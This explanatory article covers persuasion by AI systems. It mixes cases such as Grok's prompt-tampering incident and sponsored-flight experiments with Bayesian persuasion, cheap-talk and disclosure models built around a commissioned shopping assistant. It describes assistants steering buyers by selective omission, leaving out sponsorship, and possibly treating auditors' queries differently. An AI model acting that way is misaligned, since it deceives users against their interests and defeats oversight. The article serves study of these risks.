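# Persuasion by AI systems: how selective information can steer beliefs and purchases

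## What persuasion by an AI system is, and why it causes concern

An AI system persuades people when its messages shape their beliefs or choices. People ask chatbots which headphones to buy, what to make of a candidate and whether a rumour is true. On most such questions, the system can draw on far more information than the person asking, but an answer has room for only some of it. Whoever influences what the answer includes or omits can move the person towards a product or an opinion, often without making a false statement. Economists modelled this kind of influence by salespeople and prosecutors long before chatbots existed. Research on persuasion by language models, the programs behind chatbots, is much newer. Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, date it from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

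In one clumsy case in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked about. The South African government strongly denies the accusation. When a baseball podcast asked for a shortstop's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, as 404 Media reported in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent in a photograph from a dog show and got much the same response, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday. xAI blamed an employee who, it said, had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's message.

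Steering means moving a person towards an option the sender prefers, by any means short of force. Grok's replies were hopeless as steering because they repeatedly made nearly identical points, and users noticed at once. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that within a few hours Grok had stopped making these points and many of the posts had been deleted.

A shopping assistant can also persuade far less visibly. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) simulated an assistant that steers shoppers only through the question it asks. The shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. Pair B scores 10 out of 10 for comfort and pair A scores 4, while on another quality A scores 9 and B scores 4. If the maker of B is paying, the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper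 who cares a little more about comfort truthfully says so, and a separate recommending program, which has no information about the sponsor, picks B. The shopper who cares most about the quality on which A scores higher has no chance to mention it, and gets a satisfaction score of about 0.53 from B instead of 0.76 from A.

Across 40 test cases, questions of this kind raised the share of sponsored picks from 40% to 70%. The shoppers were simulated, and Li had explicitly told the assistant to leave out the rival's strong point. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit but asked the assistant to stay helpful, changed no choices. The experiment therefore demonstrates a mechanism but is little evidence of what shops do. However, commercial models also leave things out under lighter pressure. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to book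 flights and to favour certain airlines. They detected no false statements about the flights, but when the models brought up a sponsored flight unasked, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and the price 21% of the time.

### One shopper and one review

A single shopper is enough to introduce the vocabulary. She wonders whether a product will suit her. That fact, which she can't yet observe, is the *state*. She is the *receiver*, the party who gets information and then decides; the *sender* is the party that supplies information in order to influence her choice. Her *prior* is the probability she gives the state before hearing anything, say 0.3 that the product suits her. Then a *signal* arrives, a message whose likelihood depends on the state. Here it is a review, from a reviewer who praises suitable products 80% of the time and unsuitable ones 20% of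 the time. The probability she holds afterwards is her *posterior*, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(suits | praise) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Out of 100 such products, 30 would suit her, and the reviewer would praise 24 of those. The reviewer would also praise 14 of the 70 that don't suit her. So 24 of the 38 praised products would be right for her. If the reviewer had withheld praise, her belief that the product suits her would have dropped to 6/62, or about 0.10.

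Suppose an assistant now chooses which review she sees. It has five, written independently by reviewers of the same quality, and shows her a favourable one whenever there is one. A suitable product will nearly always have at least one favourable review among the five, but an unsuitable one will too about 67% of the time, because the chance that all five reviewers withhold praise is 0.8 to the fifth power, or roughly 33%. With those figures, the same formula gives a posterior of 0.39, which is what a shopper who knows how the assistant picks should believe. A shopper who thinks the review was drawn at random ends up at 0.63. If she buys whenever a product is more likely than not to suit her, the assistant's selection is enough to make her buy, even though the review is a real customer's honest opinion.

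Selective information can steer people even when they know how the sender chooses what to reveal. Bayesian persuasion, the main economic model of this steering, assumes the receiver knows the sender's rule exactly, yet the sender can often still gain.

Persuasion is distinct from coercion and lying. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Persuasion, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues use the word in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), is influence that the person could in theory resist. The most widely accepted definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so an assistant that only leaves something out is not lying.

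A true statement may still mislead. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers truthfully that her ex has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went out with her ex last night. Philosophers call this a palter. Whether it also counts as manipulation depends on which of several competing definitions one accepts.

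### Who the sender is

The chatbot delivers the message, but the aim behind it can come from at least three places.

The most obvious source of an aim to persuade is the company that runs the system, or an advertiser that pays the company. The company can write the aim into the prompt, as Wu and colleagues did for the airlines in their study, or train the model towards it. But the company as a whole may not have chosen the aim. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to bring up South Africa, as AFP reported in *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*, while xAI said the change to Grok broke company policies.

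The sender may also be an outside user. A political campaign can rent a model and use it to talk to voters, and the model's maker may not know. Lower cost makes this attractive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expect persuasive power to shift towards whoever has the expertise, money and personal data to use such systems well. A campaign that can't change a chatbot's instructions might instead try to influence the web pages the chatbot reads.

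Persuasion is hardest to define when a model pursues an aim nobody gave it. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they deliberately leave out intent. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 became convinced, after long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, that it was sentient. Google had not intended this. Rogiers and colleagues quote an older definition, in which a message is persuasive if someone *intends* it to change another's responses, which would be hard to apply to Lemoine's case. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, notes more generally that belief and intent are awkward concepts to apply to AI systems.

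But LaMDA is weak evidence for a sender with its own aim, because a belief can change by accident. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see, are a better candidate. A system built to predict what users will click could improve its score by making their tastes more predictable, for instance by showing them extreme material. It would then be pushing users consistently in a direction its designers never chose. Burtell and Woodside say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

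### The argument for concern

People who worry about AI persuasion usually have something like the following argument in mind, though they seldom set it out in full.

1. Conversation with an AI system can change what people believe and choose.
2. Those who control such systems have reason to use this.
3. People often cannot detect the influence, or cannot discount it.
4. The result is worse for them, or for the public.

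The list is close to the four aspects of manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2023), which El-Sayed and colleagues summarise as incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It leaves out intent so that it can cover all three senders, and adds the requirement that the influence works.

Showing that AI conversation changes minds requires randomly assigning people to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one and comparing them afterwards. It helps to measure behavior, such as purchases, as well as questionnaire answers, and to measure again some weeks later. But most existing experiments pay people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) points out that this measures how persuasive a chatbot is when a persuasive conversation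 takes place. In ordinary use, most people may never raise the topic, and a chatbot that raises it unprompted risks ending up like Grok. Simon likewise thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers therefore need to measure both how far a persuasive conversation moves people and how often they have one.

Shopping sites can have an obvious motive to steer customers. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives the example of sites that charge sellers a share of each item's price and so earn more when customers buy more expensive versions. But the motive has to outweigh the risk of losing users, who may leave for a competitor if they catch a chatbot steering them. It also has to influence what the chatbot does. Li's mild instruction had no effect, but the airline preference that Wu and colleagues gave their models, also only a suggestion, affected much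 of what those models told customers. Evidence for the second premise would therefore include both payments, instructions or training that favour some outcome and tests of whether the resulting system acts on them. If a model has an aim of its own, there is no contract or instruction to find, so the evidence has to come from tests.

Detecting steering and discounting it are different abilities, and the argument holds if people lack either one. The shopper with the five reviews detects the steering if she realises that someone picked the review for her. She discounts it if she lowers her belief from 0.63 to 0.39, which requires knowing roughly how many reviews she didn't see. A "Sponsored" label helps her detect the steering but hardly helps her discount it. An experiment on this premise should therefore test both abilities. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas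 and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did so by checking whether people choosing an e-book noticed the promotion and, separately, whether a label weakened its effect.

Outsiders may be no better than the shopper at detecting steering. In Li's headphone example, two people with opposite tastes give the same answer to the same question and get the same recommendation, which is right for only one of them. An auditor can't tell from the transcript which one. When Li had another model judge 20 of the steered conversations, it rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer, but on a separate criterion it found that in all 20 the question had failed to cover the real trade-off between the products. An auditor who knows to check the questions can catch this kind of steering, even without being able to identify whom it hurt.

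That leaves harm, which has to be measured against a benchmark. Steering someone towards the product that suits them best does them no harm, and in 16 of Li's 40 cases the sponsored product was the best one. In the other 24, the average loss was 0.09 on the satisfaction scale. Li could calculate this loss because Li had invented the shoppers' preferences. With real people, researchers have to use less direct measures, such as the price people paid or what they would have chosen with all the facts.

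Persuasion can also do good. El-Sayed and colleagues mention people who sign up to be persuaded because they want to lose weight or learn a skill. But even honest persuasion can lead to harm. In their example, sound arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

Harm to the public needs to be measured separately from harm to individuals. A shift in opinion too small for any one voter to notice or regret could still decide a close election, so a study that finds no individual worse off would not rule out harm to the public.

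The four premises must also be true of the same situation. A strong motive in online retail and a large effect in a political experiment are not enough to support a conclusion about either shopping or voting. A retailer that wants to steer its customers' purchases may have no interest in their politics, and a method that sells headphones may not change voters' views on taxation.

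## Bayesian persuasion: steering a rational listener by choosing what to reveal

Knowing how the assistant picked the one review she saw could help the shopper with the five reviews protect herself, but it may not be enough. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved that a sender can steer even a perfectly rational receiver who knows how the information was chosen and what the sender wants.

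### The prosecutor and the judge

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction. He and the judge both start out believing that the defendant has a 0.3 probability of being guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. He can't lie about what he finds or hide it, because the law obliges him to report the full outcome of his investigation. But he decides what to investigate, such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness.

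If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, and if he uncovers the whole truth, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 out of every 7 innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. Her decision is still rational, because after an incriminating result guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she can do no better by acquitting.

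### The same scheme in a shop

The same setup applies when a shopping assistant takes the prosecutor's place and a buyer takes the judge's. A product suits her with probability 0.3, and she buys it if she thinks the chance is at least 0.5. The assistant earns a commission on each sale and can find out whether the product suits her. It then either recommends the product or advises against it.

The assistant follows a signalling scheme, a rule that fixes the probability of each message in each state. Here the rule comes down to two numbers: the probability *p* of recommending the product when it suits the buyer, and the probability *q* of recommending it when it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives her belief after a recommendation:

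P(suits | recommended) = 0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 0.7*q*)

The assistant wants to recommend as often as it can while keeping this belief at 0.5 or more. The choice of *p* is easy. Raising it makes recommendations both more frequent and more believable, so the assistant should set *p* = 1 and always recommend a product that suits. Raising *q* also makes recommendations more frequent, but it makes them less believable, and the assistant can go on only until the buyer stops listening:

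0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*) ≥ 0.5, which means 0.7*q* ≤ 0.3, or *q* ≤ 3/7

At *q* = 3/7, the assistant recommends the product 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of the time, and a recommendation raises the buyer's belief that the product suits them to exactly 0.5. Out of 100 buyers, the product suits 30. The assistant recommends it to all of them and to another 30 whom it doesn't suit. All 60 buy, twice as many as the product suits, even though they know the assistant's rule. On average, the buyers are no worse off than if they had never consulted the assistant.

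The scheme works only because the assistant turns 40 buyers away. If it recommended the product to everyone, a recommendation would carry no information, the buyer's belief would stay at 0.3, and she would never buy. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't for them, which gains him credibility with the rest.

A buyer whom the assistant turns away can be certain that the product doesn't suit her, while a buyer who gets a recommendation is only just confident enough to buy. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both properties hold well beyond this example. If recommendations left buyers more confident than they needed to be, the assistant could sell to a few more people whom the product doesn't suit. The model assumes that a buyer goes ahead when she thinks the probability that the product suits her is exactly 0.5, but dropping this assumption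 barely changes the result. If the assistant recommended the product to 42% of the people it doesn't suit, instead of about 43%, a recommendation would raise that probability to 0.505 and the assistant would still sell to 59.4% of buyers.

In practice, a chatbot would probably write a few paragraphs on battery life and comfort and perhaps quote a review. The model also covers answers like this, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any scheme is equivalent to one in which each message is a recommended action and the receiver follows it. The assistant can convey its recommendation without saying anything false. It could describe only the product's strengths to the 60 buyers it wants to convince and mention the decisive drawback to the other 40. A buyer who knew this rule would treat an answer without drawbacks as a recommendation to buy.

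### The general model

The general version has the same parts:

- a set of possible states, written ω, and a prior μ₀ that the sender and receiver share;
- a set of actions *a*, from which the receiver picks one;
- a payoff *u*(*a*, ω) for the receiver and a payoff *v*(*a*, ω) for the sender, both of which depend on the action and may depend on the state;
- a signalling scheme π(*s* | ω), the probability of message *s* in state ω.

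The sender chooses the scheme, and the receiver sees which one. A message then arrives, and the receiver updates her prior to a posterior μ by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff for her. The sender looks for the scheme that maximizes its own expected payoff, given how she will respond. The sender can't pay her, threaten her or change her options.

One constraint limits what any scheme can do: the posteriors must average to the prior. If τ(μ) is the probability that the receiver ends up with posterior μ, then

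Σ τ(μ) × μ = μ₀

In the running example, the average belief after talking to the assistant is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before. It stays the same because a rational person can't expect to become more optimistic. If she thought that talking to the assistant would raise her belief on average, she should already hold the higher belief. So the assistant can't make buyers more optimistic overall, but it can change how their beliefs are spread. All 100 buyers start at 0.3, where none of them buys, and the assistant moves 60 of them to 0.5 and the other 40 to zero.

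Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint. Any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can arise from some scheme, and they give the formula for finding it:

π(*s* | ω) = μₛ(ω) × τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω)

Here μₛ(ω) is the receiver's probability of state ω after message *s*. The formula gives the probability of recommending a product that doesn't suit as 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is 3/7, as before. The sender can therefore choose the distribution of beliefs it likes best, then work out which messages produce it.

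### Finding the best scheme on a graph

With two states, we can find the best spread from a graph. The horizontal axis shows the buyer's belief that the product suits her, and the vertical axis shows the assistant's expected payoff at that belief, counting a sale as 1. The graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

If the assistant spreads beliefs between two values, its average payoff lies on the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph. The *concave closure* shows the highest average payoff it can reach from each prior. This is the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards, like a string stretched tightly over the top. Over the step, it rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the share of buyers who buy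 under the best scheme. That scheme produces the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping part, 0 and 0.5. Telling everyone the truth would spread beliefs between 0 and 1, and the line between those points has a height of 0.3 at the prior.

The sender gains from persuasion when the string lies above the graph at the prior. For the step, this means any prior strictly between 0 and 0.5. A buyer who starts at 0.5 or above will buy anyway, so the assistant does best to reveal nothing.

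With more states the graph becomes hard to draw, but Kamenica and Gentzkow give a test that doesn't need one. The sender gains if there is some information it would want to share and the receiver strictly prefers her default choice to the alternatives, so that a little bad news won't change it. The second condition almost always holds when she has a finite list of options. The first holds whenever the sender only wants one particular option chosen, as a seller usually does, and the receiver wouldn't choose that option by default. So sellers can usually gain by choosing what to reveal, although the gain may be tiny.

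The shape of the graph also determines how much the sender should reveal. If the graph bends downwards everywhere (is concave), a line between any two of its points runs below it, so spreading the listener's beliefs apart can only lower the sender's expected payoff, and the sender should reveal nothing. If it bends upwards everywhere (is convex), the sender wants beliefs as far apart as possible and should disclose everything.

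Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist who decides whether to fund a study. A politician wants to choose the policy that is best for society, while the lobbyist favours a weighted average of that policy and a fixed, extreme target. If more than half the weight is on what is best for society, the lobbyist should fund a study that reveals everything. If less than half is, the lobbyist should fund no study. How extreme the target is doesn't affect this choice, because the lobbyist bears the loss from it whatever the study finds.

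This example doesn't fit real lobbying well. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that industry-funded studies often favour the industry more than independent studies do, whereas the lobbyist in their example would never pay for a slanted study. They suggest that real audiences may not be fully rational, that real lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that the payoffs may differ from those in the example. The model is a better guide to what a sender could achieve under stated conditions than to what senders usually do.

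### Why it helps to know the buyer

A buyer whose interests are closer to the seller's can get worse information, because she is easier to convince. If the buyer in the running example needed a belief of only 0.4 to buy, the assistant could recommend unsuitable products about 64% of the time instead of 43%. An assistant therefore has a reason to learn about each buyer.

Suppose everyone's prior is still 0.3, but half of buyers buy once their belief reaches 0.4 and the other half only once it reaches 0.8. An advertiser that must use one public scheme can aim for either threshold. If it aims for 0.4, it can recommend the product 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the time, but only the first half of buyers will respond, so it sells to 37.5% of buyers on average. If it aims for 0.8, it can recommend the product only 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the time, but everyone responds, so it again sells to 37.5% on average. No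 public scheme does better. The graph now has two steps, one up to 0.5 at a belief of 0.4 and another up to 1 at a belief of 0.8, and the string touches the corners of both as it rises from zero.

An assistant that knows each buyer's threshold can use a separate scheme for each group. It then sells to 75% of the easier buyers and 37.5% of the harder ones, an average of 56.25%. That is 50% more sales than a single scheme would produce with the same product and facts.

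| Scheme | Easier buyers who buy | Harder buyers who buy | Average | Easier buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, aimed at 0.4 | 75% | 0% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Public, aimed at 0.8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.15 |
| Tailored to each buyer | 75% | 37.5% | 56.25% | 0 |

The last column shows who loses from tailoring. Let a buyer's payoff be her belief minus her threshold if she buys, and zero if she doesn't. Under the public scheme aimed at 0.8, an easier buyer gets a recommendation 37.5% of the time, and each one raises her belief to 0.8 when 0.4 would have been enough. Her expected surplus is 0.375 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.15, not far below the 0.18 she would get from the full truth. Tailoring reduces it to zero, because the assistant now raises her belief to exactly 0.4. Under the public scheme, she had benefited from the harder buyers, because she received the same good information the advertiser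 had to provide to convince them.

She loses nothing if the public scheme was aimed at 0.4, because she had no surplus under that scheme. The advertiser is indifferent between the two public schemes here only because the groups are equally large. If the easier buyers were a slight majority, it would aim at 0.4, and if they were a slight minority, it would aim at 0.8. How much people lose from tailoring therefore depends on which group the public scheme was aimed at.

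The assistant's gain also depends on how it learns the threshold. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, study a sender who has to ask. They prove that, with two actions and payoffs like the ones here, a sender who adapts its scheme to the receiver's answer does no better than with a single public scheme. The easier buyer has a reason to lie, because claiming a threshold of 0.8 gets her the more informative scheme and lets her keep her 0.15. So all of the extra 18.75 percentage points must come from what the assistant knows without asking, perhaps from her past purchases, or from buyers who answer frankly without thinking about how the assistant will use the answer, as the simulated shoppers in Li's headphone experiment did. The paper also shows that this equivalence breaks down when the receiver has more than two actions, so when a buyer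 chooses from a whole catalogue, the assistant may gain by asking questions even if she is wary.

When a group decides together, a sender may be able to persuade it with public information alone, without private messages. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes three voters who decide by simple majority on a proposal that will make one of them gain 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each. Each is equally likely to be the winner, so all three would vote no. A politician then commissions a public study that identifies one of the two losers. The remaining two voters now each have an even chance of being the winner, so they expect a small gain and vote yes. The proposal passes every time, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

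### Outside information and timing

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show how to extend the model to a buyer who learns something else after hearing from the assistant. Suppose she always reads one independent review before deciding, from a reviewer who praises 80% of suitable products and 20% of unsuitable ones. If the assistant keeps its original scheme, a recommendation raises her belief that the product is suitable to 0.5. Half of the reviews she then reads are unfavourable, and an unfavourable one lowers her belief to 0.2. She therefore buys only after a favourable review, and sales fall from 60% to 30%.

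The assistant's best scheme now leaves the buyer with a belief of either 0.2, where a favourable review is just enough to make her buy, or 0.8, where an unfavourable one is not quite enough to stop her. This sells to about 43% of buyers. But 38% would have bought after reading the review alone, so the assistant's contribution has shrunk from 60 percentage points to about 5. This assumes that the assistant cannot influence which review she reads.

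Conversations also go on for many turns, but if the fact in question is fixed and the buyer decides once, splitting a message into several gains the sender nothing, because her final beliefs must still average to the prior. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) shows that timing matters when the facts change. In its example, an office worker stops to check for email once he thinks it likely enough that a message has arrived, and a principal who sees the inbox wants him to keep working. Suppose emails arrive at random, once an hour on average, and the worker stops when his belief passes 0.5. If he hears nothing, he stops after about 42 minutes. If his computer beeps as soon as an email arrives, he knows the inbox is empty until he hears the beep, and he works for an hour on average. The principal does best by delaying the beep by 42 minutes. Until it sounds, the worker knows only that nothing had arrived up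 to 42 minutes ago, so his belief climbs to 0.5 and stays there, and he works for about 102 minutes on average. Ely finds that the best policy at each moment solves a version of the static problem in which the sender also counts the value of being able to persuade later.

Ely's worker thinks only about the present. If the receiver looks ahead and has a wider choice of actions, the sender can also threaten to stop providing information. *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) models a receiver who tries to match his action to a changing state, while the sender wants him to choose an action somewhat above it. The sender can get him to do so by promising information about the future and cutting it off permanently if he disobeys. This works even when he knows the current state perfectly. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) proves that over repeated rounds, the best scheme of promises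 and threats is never worse for the sender than repeating the best one-shot scheme. People who rely on an assistant every day are more like Ball's receiver than like someone buying one pair of headphones.

### What the result depends on

The 60% figure depends on four assumptions: the sender sticks to its scheme, the receiver knows the scheme, the two share a prior, and the receiver updates correctly.

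The first of these, commitment, matters most. Even when the assistant knows that a product doesn't suit the buyer, it would rather recommend it, and if she expects it to do so every time, she will ignore its recommendations. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that the commitment assumption is strong, but they list settings where it is a fair approximation. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools fix their grading policies in advance, and companies register drug trials before enrolling anyone. In a free software trial, the customer sees both the test and the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as it would in any other communication game with the same rational receiver, so 60% is a ceiling for senders without commitment.

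A chatbot partly fits the assumption because the same model, with the same prompt, answers many people. Its behaviour is therefore closer to a grading policy than to a salesman's improvisation. But the company can change the prompt at any time, and xAI says a single employee rewrote Grok's.

Knowing the scheme is harder still, because buyers normally see one answer and not the rule that produced it. If they believe that the assistant recommends only products that suit them, it can recommend everything and sell to all 100. The best scheme raises buyers' belief just enough to make them buy, so they stop buying if they overestimate how often it recommends unsuitable products. For example, if they suspect that it recommends half of the unsuitable products, when the true figure is 3 in 7, a recommendation raises their belief that a product suits them to only 0.46, and they buy nothing.

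The rule also leaves no margin for a more pessimistic buyer. A buyer who starts at 0.2 instead of 0.3 reaches only 0.37 after the same recommendation. Kamenica and Gentzkow think a shared prior is natural when the question is whether a product matches one person's tastes, and less so when it is how good the product is overall. Their model also assumes that the sender initially knows no more than the receiver. An assistant that already knows the answer fits the model only if its rule for what to reveal was set before it learned the answer.

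Finally, the 60% limit assumes that the buyer calculates the probabilities correctly. If she forgets that only 30% of such products suit her and starts from even odds, a recommendation will raise her belief that the product suits her to 0.7. The assistant could then recommend many more unsuitable products before she stopped following its recommendations.

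## When the listener cannot check the sender: cheap talk, disclosure and costly signals

The assistant in the running example could sell to 60% of buyers because it had to follow a rule the buyers knew. Other models make different assumptions about what, if anything, stops it from recommending the product to everyone.

### Cheap talk

Suppose nothing stops an AI system from recommending a product to everyone. Its recommendations are then cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, that nobody can check and that commit nobody to anything. Buyers expect this, so they ignore the recommendations and nobody buys.

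Using several grades of praise wouldn't help. The assistant would always pick whichever message sells best, so all the messages it uses must sell equally well. The buyer's beliefs must still average to 0.3, so at least one message leaves her belief at 0.3 or below. That message sells nothing, so none of the others can sell anything either. Wolitzky (2024) gives this as a standard case in which communication fails, because the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is (*Lecture 4*, MIT course notes).

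Cheap talk conveys more information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the sender then gives a coarse answer, which only identifies a range containing the truth. Suppose a buyer needs a laptop with a power rating between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the assistant wants her to buy one rated 10 points higher than she needs. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred rating. If she took the assistant's figures at face value, it would add 10 to all of them, and if she learned to subtract 10, it would add 20. But it can credibly tell her whether she needs more or less than 30. She then buys a laptop rated 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When she needs exactly 30, the assistant prefers a 40, which is equally far from both. When she needs less, its preferred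 rating is closer to 15, and when she needs more, it is closer to 65, so the assistant gains nothing by lying. If the assistant's preferred rating is *b* points above what she needs, the dividing line is 50 − 2*b*, so once *b* reaches 25 the assistant can't tell her anything useful.

Wolitzky also describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh closer to ordinary shopping. A seller has two products and earns the same on either, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller can truthfully say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both sides. So an assistant that can't credibly tell a shopper to buy may still be able to credibly say which product is better. However, the seller is exactly indifferent between the two messages, and Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust. A small private reason to favour one product, such as a slightly higher commission,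 could determine what the seller says.

### Verifiable disclosure

In another case, the assistant has evidence that it can withhold but can't fake, such as a certified test of whether the product suits the buyer. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats it and cheap talk as the two main approaches to strategic communication. When the product suits the buyer, the assistant shows her the test. When it doesn't, the assistant stays silent, and she infers that the product doesn't suit her because the assistant would have shown a good result. She buys exactly when the product suits her, so 30% of buyers buy.

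The same reasoning works with many levels of quality, although it takes more steps. Suppose products come in grades 1 to 5, all equally common. Buyers pay according to the grade they expect, and each seller can prove its grade or say nothing.

1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average grade, 3. Sellers of 4s and 5s would get a better price by proving their grades, so they do.
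2. Silence now means a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Sellers of 3s now gain by proving their grade.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5, so sellers of 2s prove theirs too.
4. Only sellers of 1s have no reason to speak, and buyers correctly treat silence as a 1.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. It reveals everything without a disclosure law, but only if showing evidence takes little money or effort and buyers know that the seller has it. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence becomes ambiguous when the seller may have no evidence. Suppose a product suits 70 buyers out of 100 and doesn't suit the other 30, and the assistant has test results for half of each group. It shows the 35 good results and hides the 15 bad ones. That leaves 65 buyers who hear nothing, 35 of whom the product suits. They each put the chance that it suits them at 35/65, or about 0.54, so they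 all buy, including the 30 whom it doesn't suit.

The table compares the three models in the original example, where the product suits 30 buyers out of 100. Each buyer's threshold is 0.5, and her surplus when she buys is again her belief minus that threshold.

| Model | Suited buyers who buy | Unsuited buyers who buy | Total sales | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0% | 0 |
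| Verifiable disclosure | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30% | 0.15 |
| Commitment | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 60% | 0 |

The assistant does best with commitment, and the buyer does best with evidence.

Evidence helps the buyer less if the assistant can keep running tests until it gets a favourable result. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a sender who runs several tests in private and discloses only the results it chooses. Under general conditions, this sender can do as well as one with full commitment. In the running example, suppose the buyer knows that the assistant can run two independent tests. Each always favours a suitable product and favours an unsuitable one 24.4% of the time. With two attempts, an unsuitable product gets at least one favourable result 43% of the time, the same 3 in 7 as in the commitment scheme, and 60% of buyers buy. The assistant achieves this without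 making a promise or faking a result. But the outcome depends on the buyer knowing how many tests the assistant can run. If she thinks it can run ten, a favourable result raises her belief that the product is suitable only to 0.31, and she doesn't buy.

### Costly signals

A sender with no evidence may still be able to make its claim credible by doing something that would not be worthwhile if the claim were false. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, able workers find education easier than others do. A degree can therefore be worth the effort only for them, so employers can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful.

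A refund guarantee can do the same for the assistant. Suppose it earns $10 per sale, buyers return 5% of the products that suit them and 80% of those that don't, and each return costs the assistant $20. The guarantee costs it an average of $1 when the product suits the buyer and $16 when it doesn't. The assistant therefore makes $9 by guaranteeing a suitable product and loses $6 by guaranteeing an unsuitable one, so it guarantees only the suitable ones. Buyers who rely on the guarantee make the same purchases as under verifiable disclosure. If a return cost the assistant only $10, it would still make $2 on each unsuitable product and would guarantee everything. Buyers could then still get their money back, but they couldn't use the guarantee to tell which products suit them.

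A language model's words can't serve as this kind of signal, because an enthusiastic paragraph is as easy to generate for a bad product as for a good one. The costly signal has to come from whoever operates the model. The operator could agree to repay its commission on returned goods. It could publish the model's instructions, which would do it more harm if they contained something embarrassing. It could also have the assistant advise a regular customer against a purchase, giving up a commission now to keep her trust. This last signal is easier to fake, since the assistant could give honest advice about cheap items and then exploit her trust when she buys a car. Refunds have no obvious equivalent in politics, because voters can't take back their votes.

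### Can an AI system commit?

The best argument that an AI system can commit to a recommendation policy is that outsiders can test it. A human salesman makes each pitch once, but an auditor can put the same question to a chatbot thousands of times. With 1,000 invented buyers, 700 of whom the product doesn't suit, the auditor could estimate the share of unsuited buyers who are told to buy it to within about 4 percentage points. Buyers should stop following the chatbot's recommendations once that share passes 3 in 7, about 43%. The audit would probably catch a chatbot that recommended the product to half of the people it doesn't suit, but could miss one that was only slightly over the limit.

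But the audit describes the system only on the day of the test, and the operator can change the instructions afterwards. The operator might also be able to recognise an auditor's questions and treat them differently.

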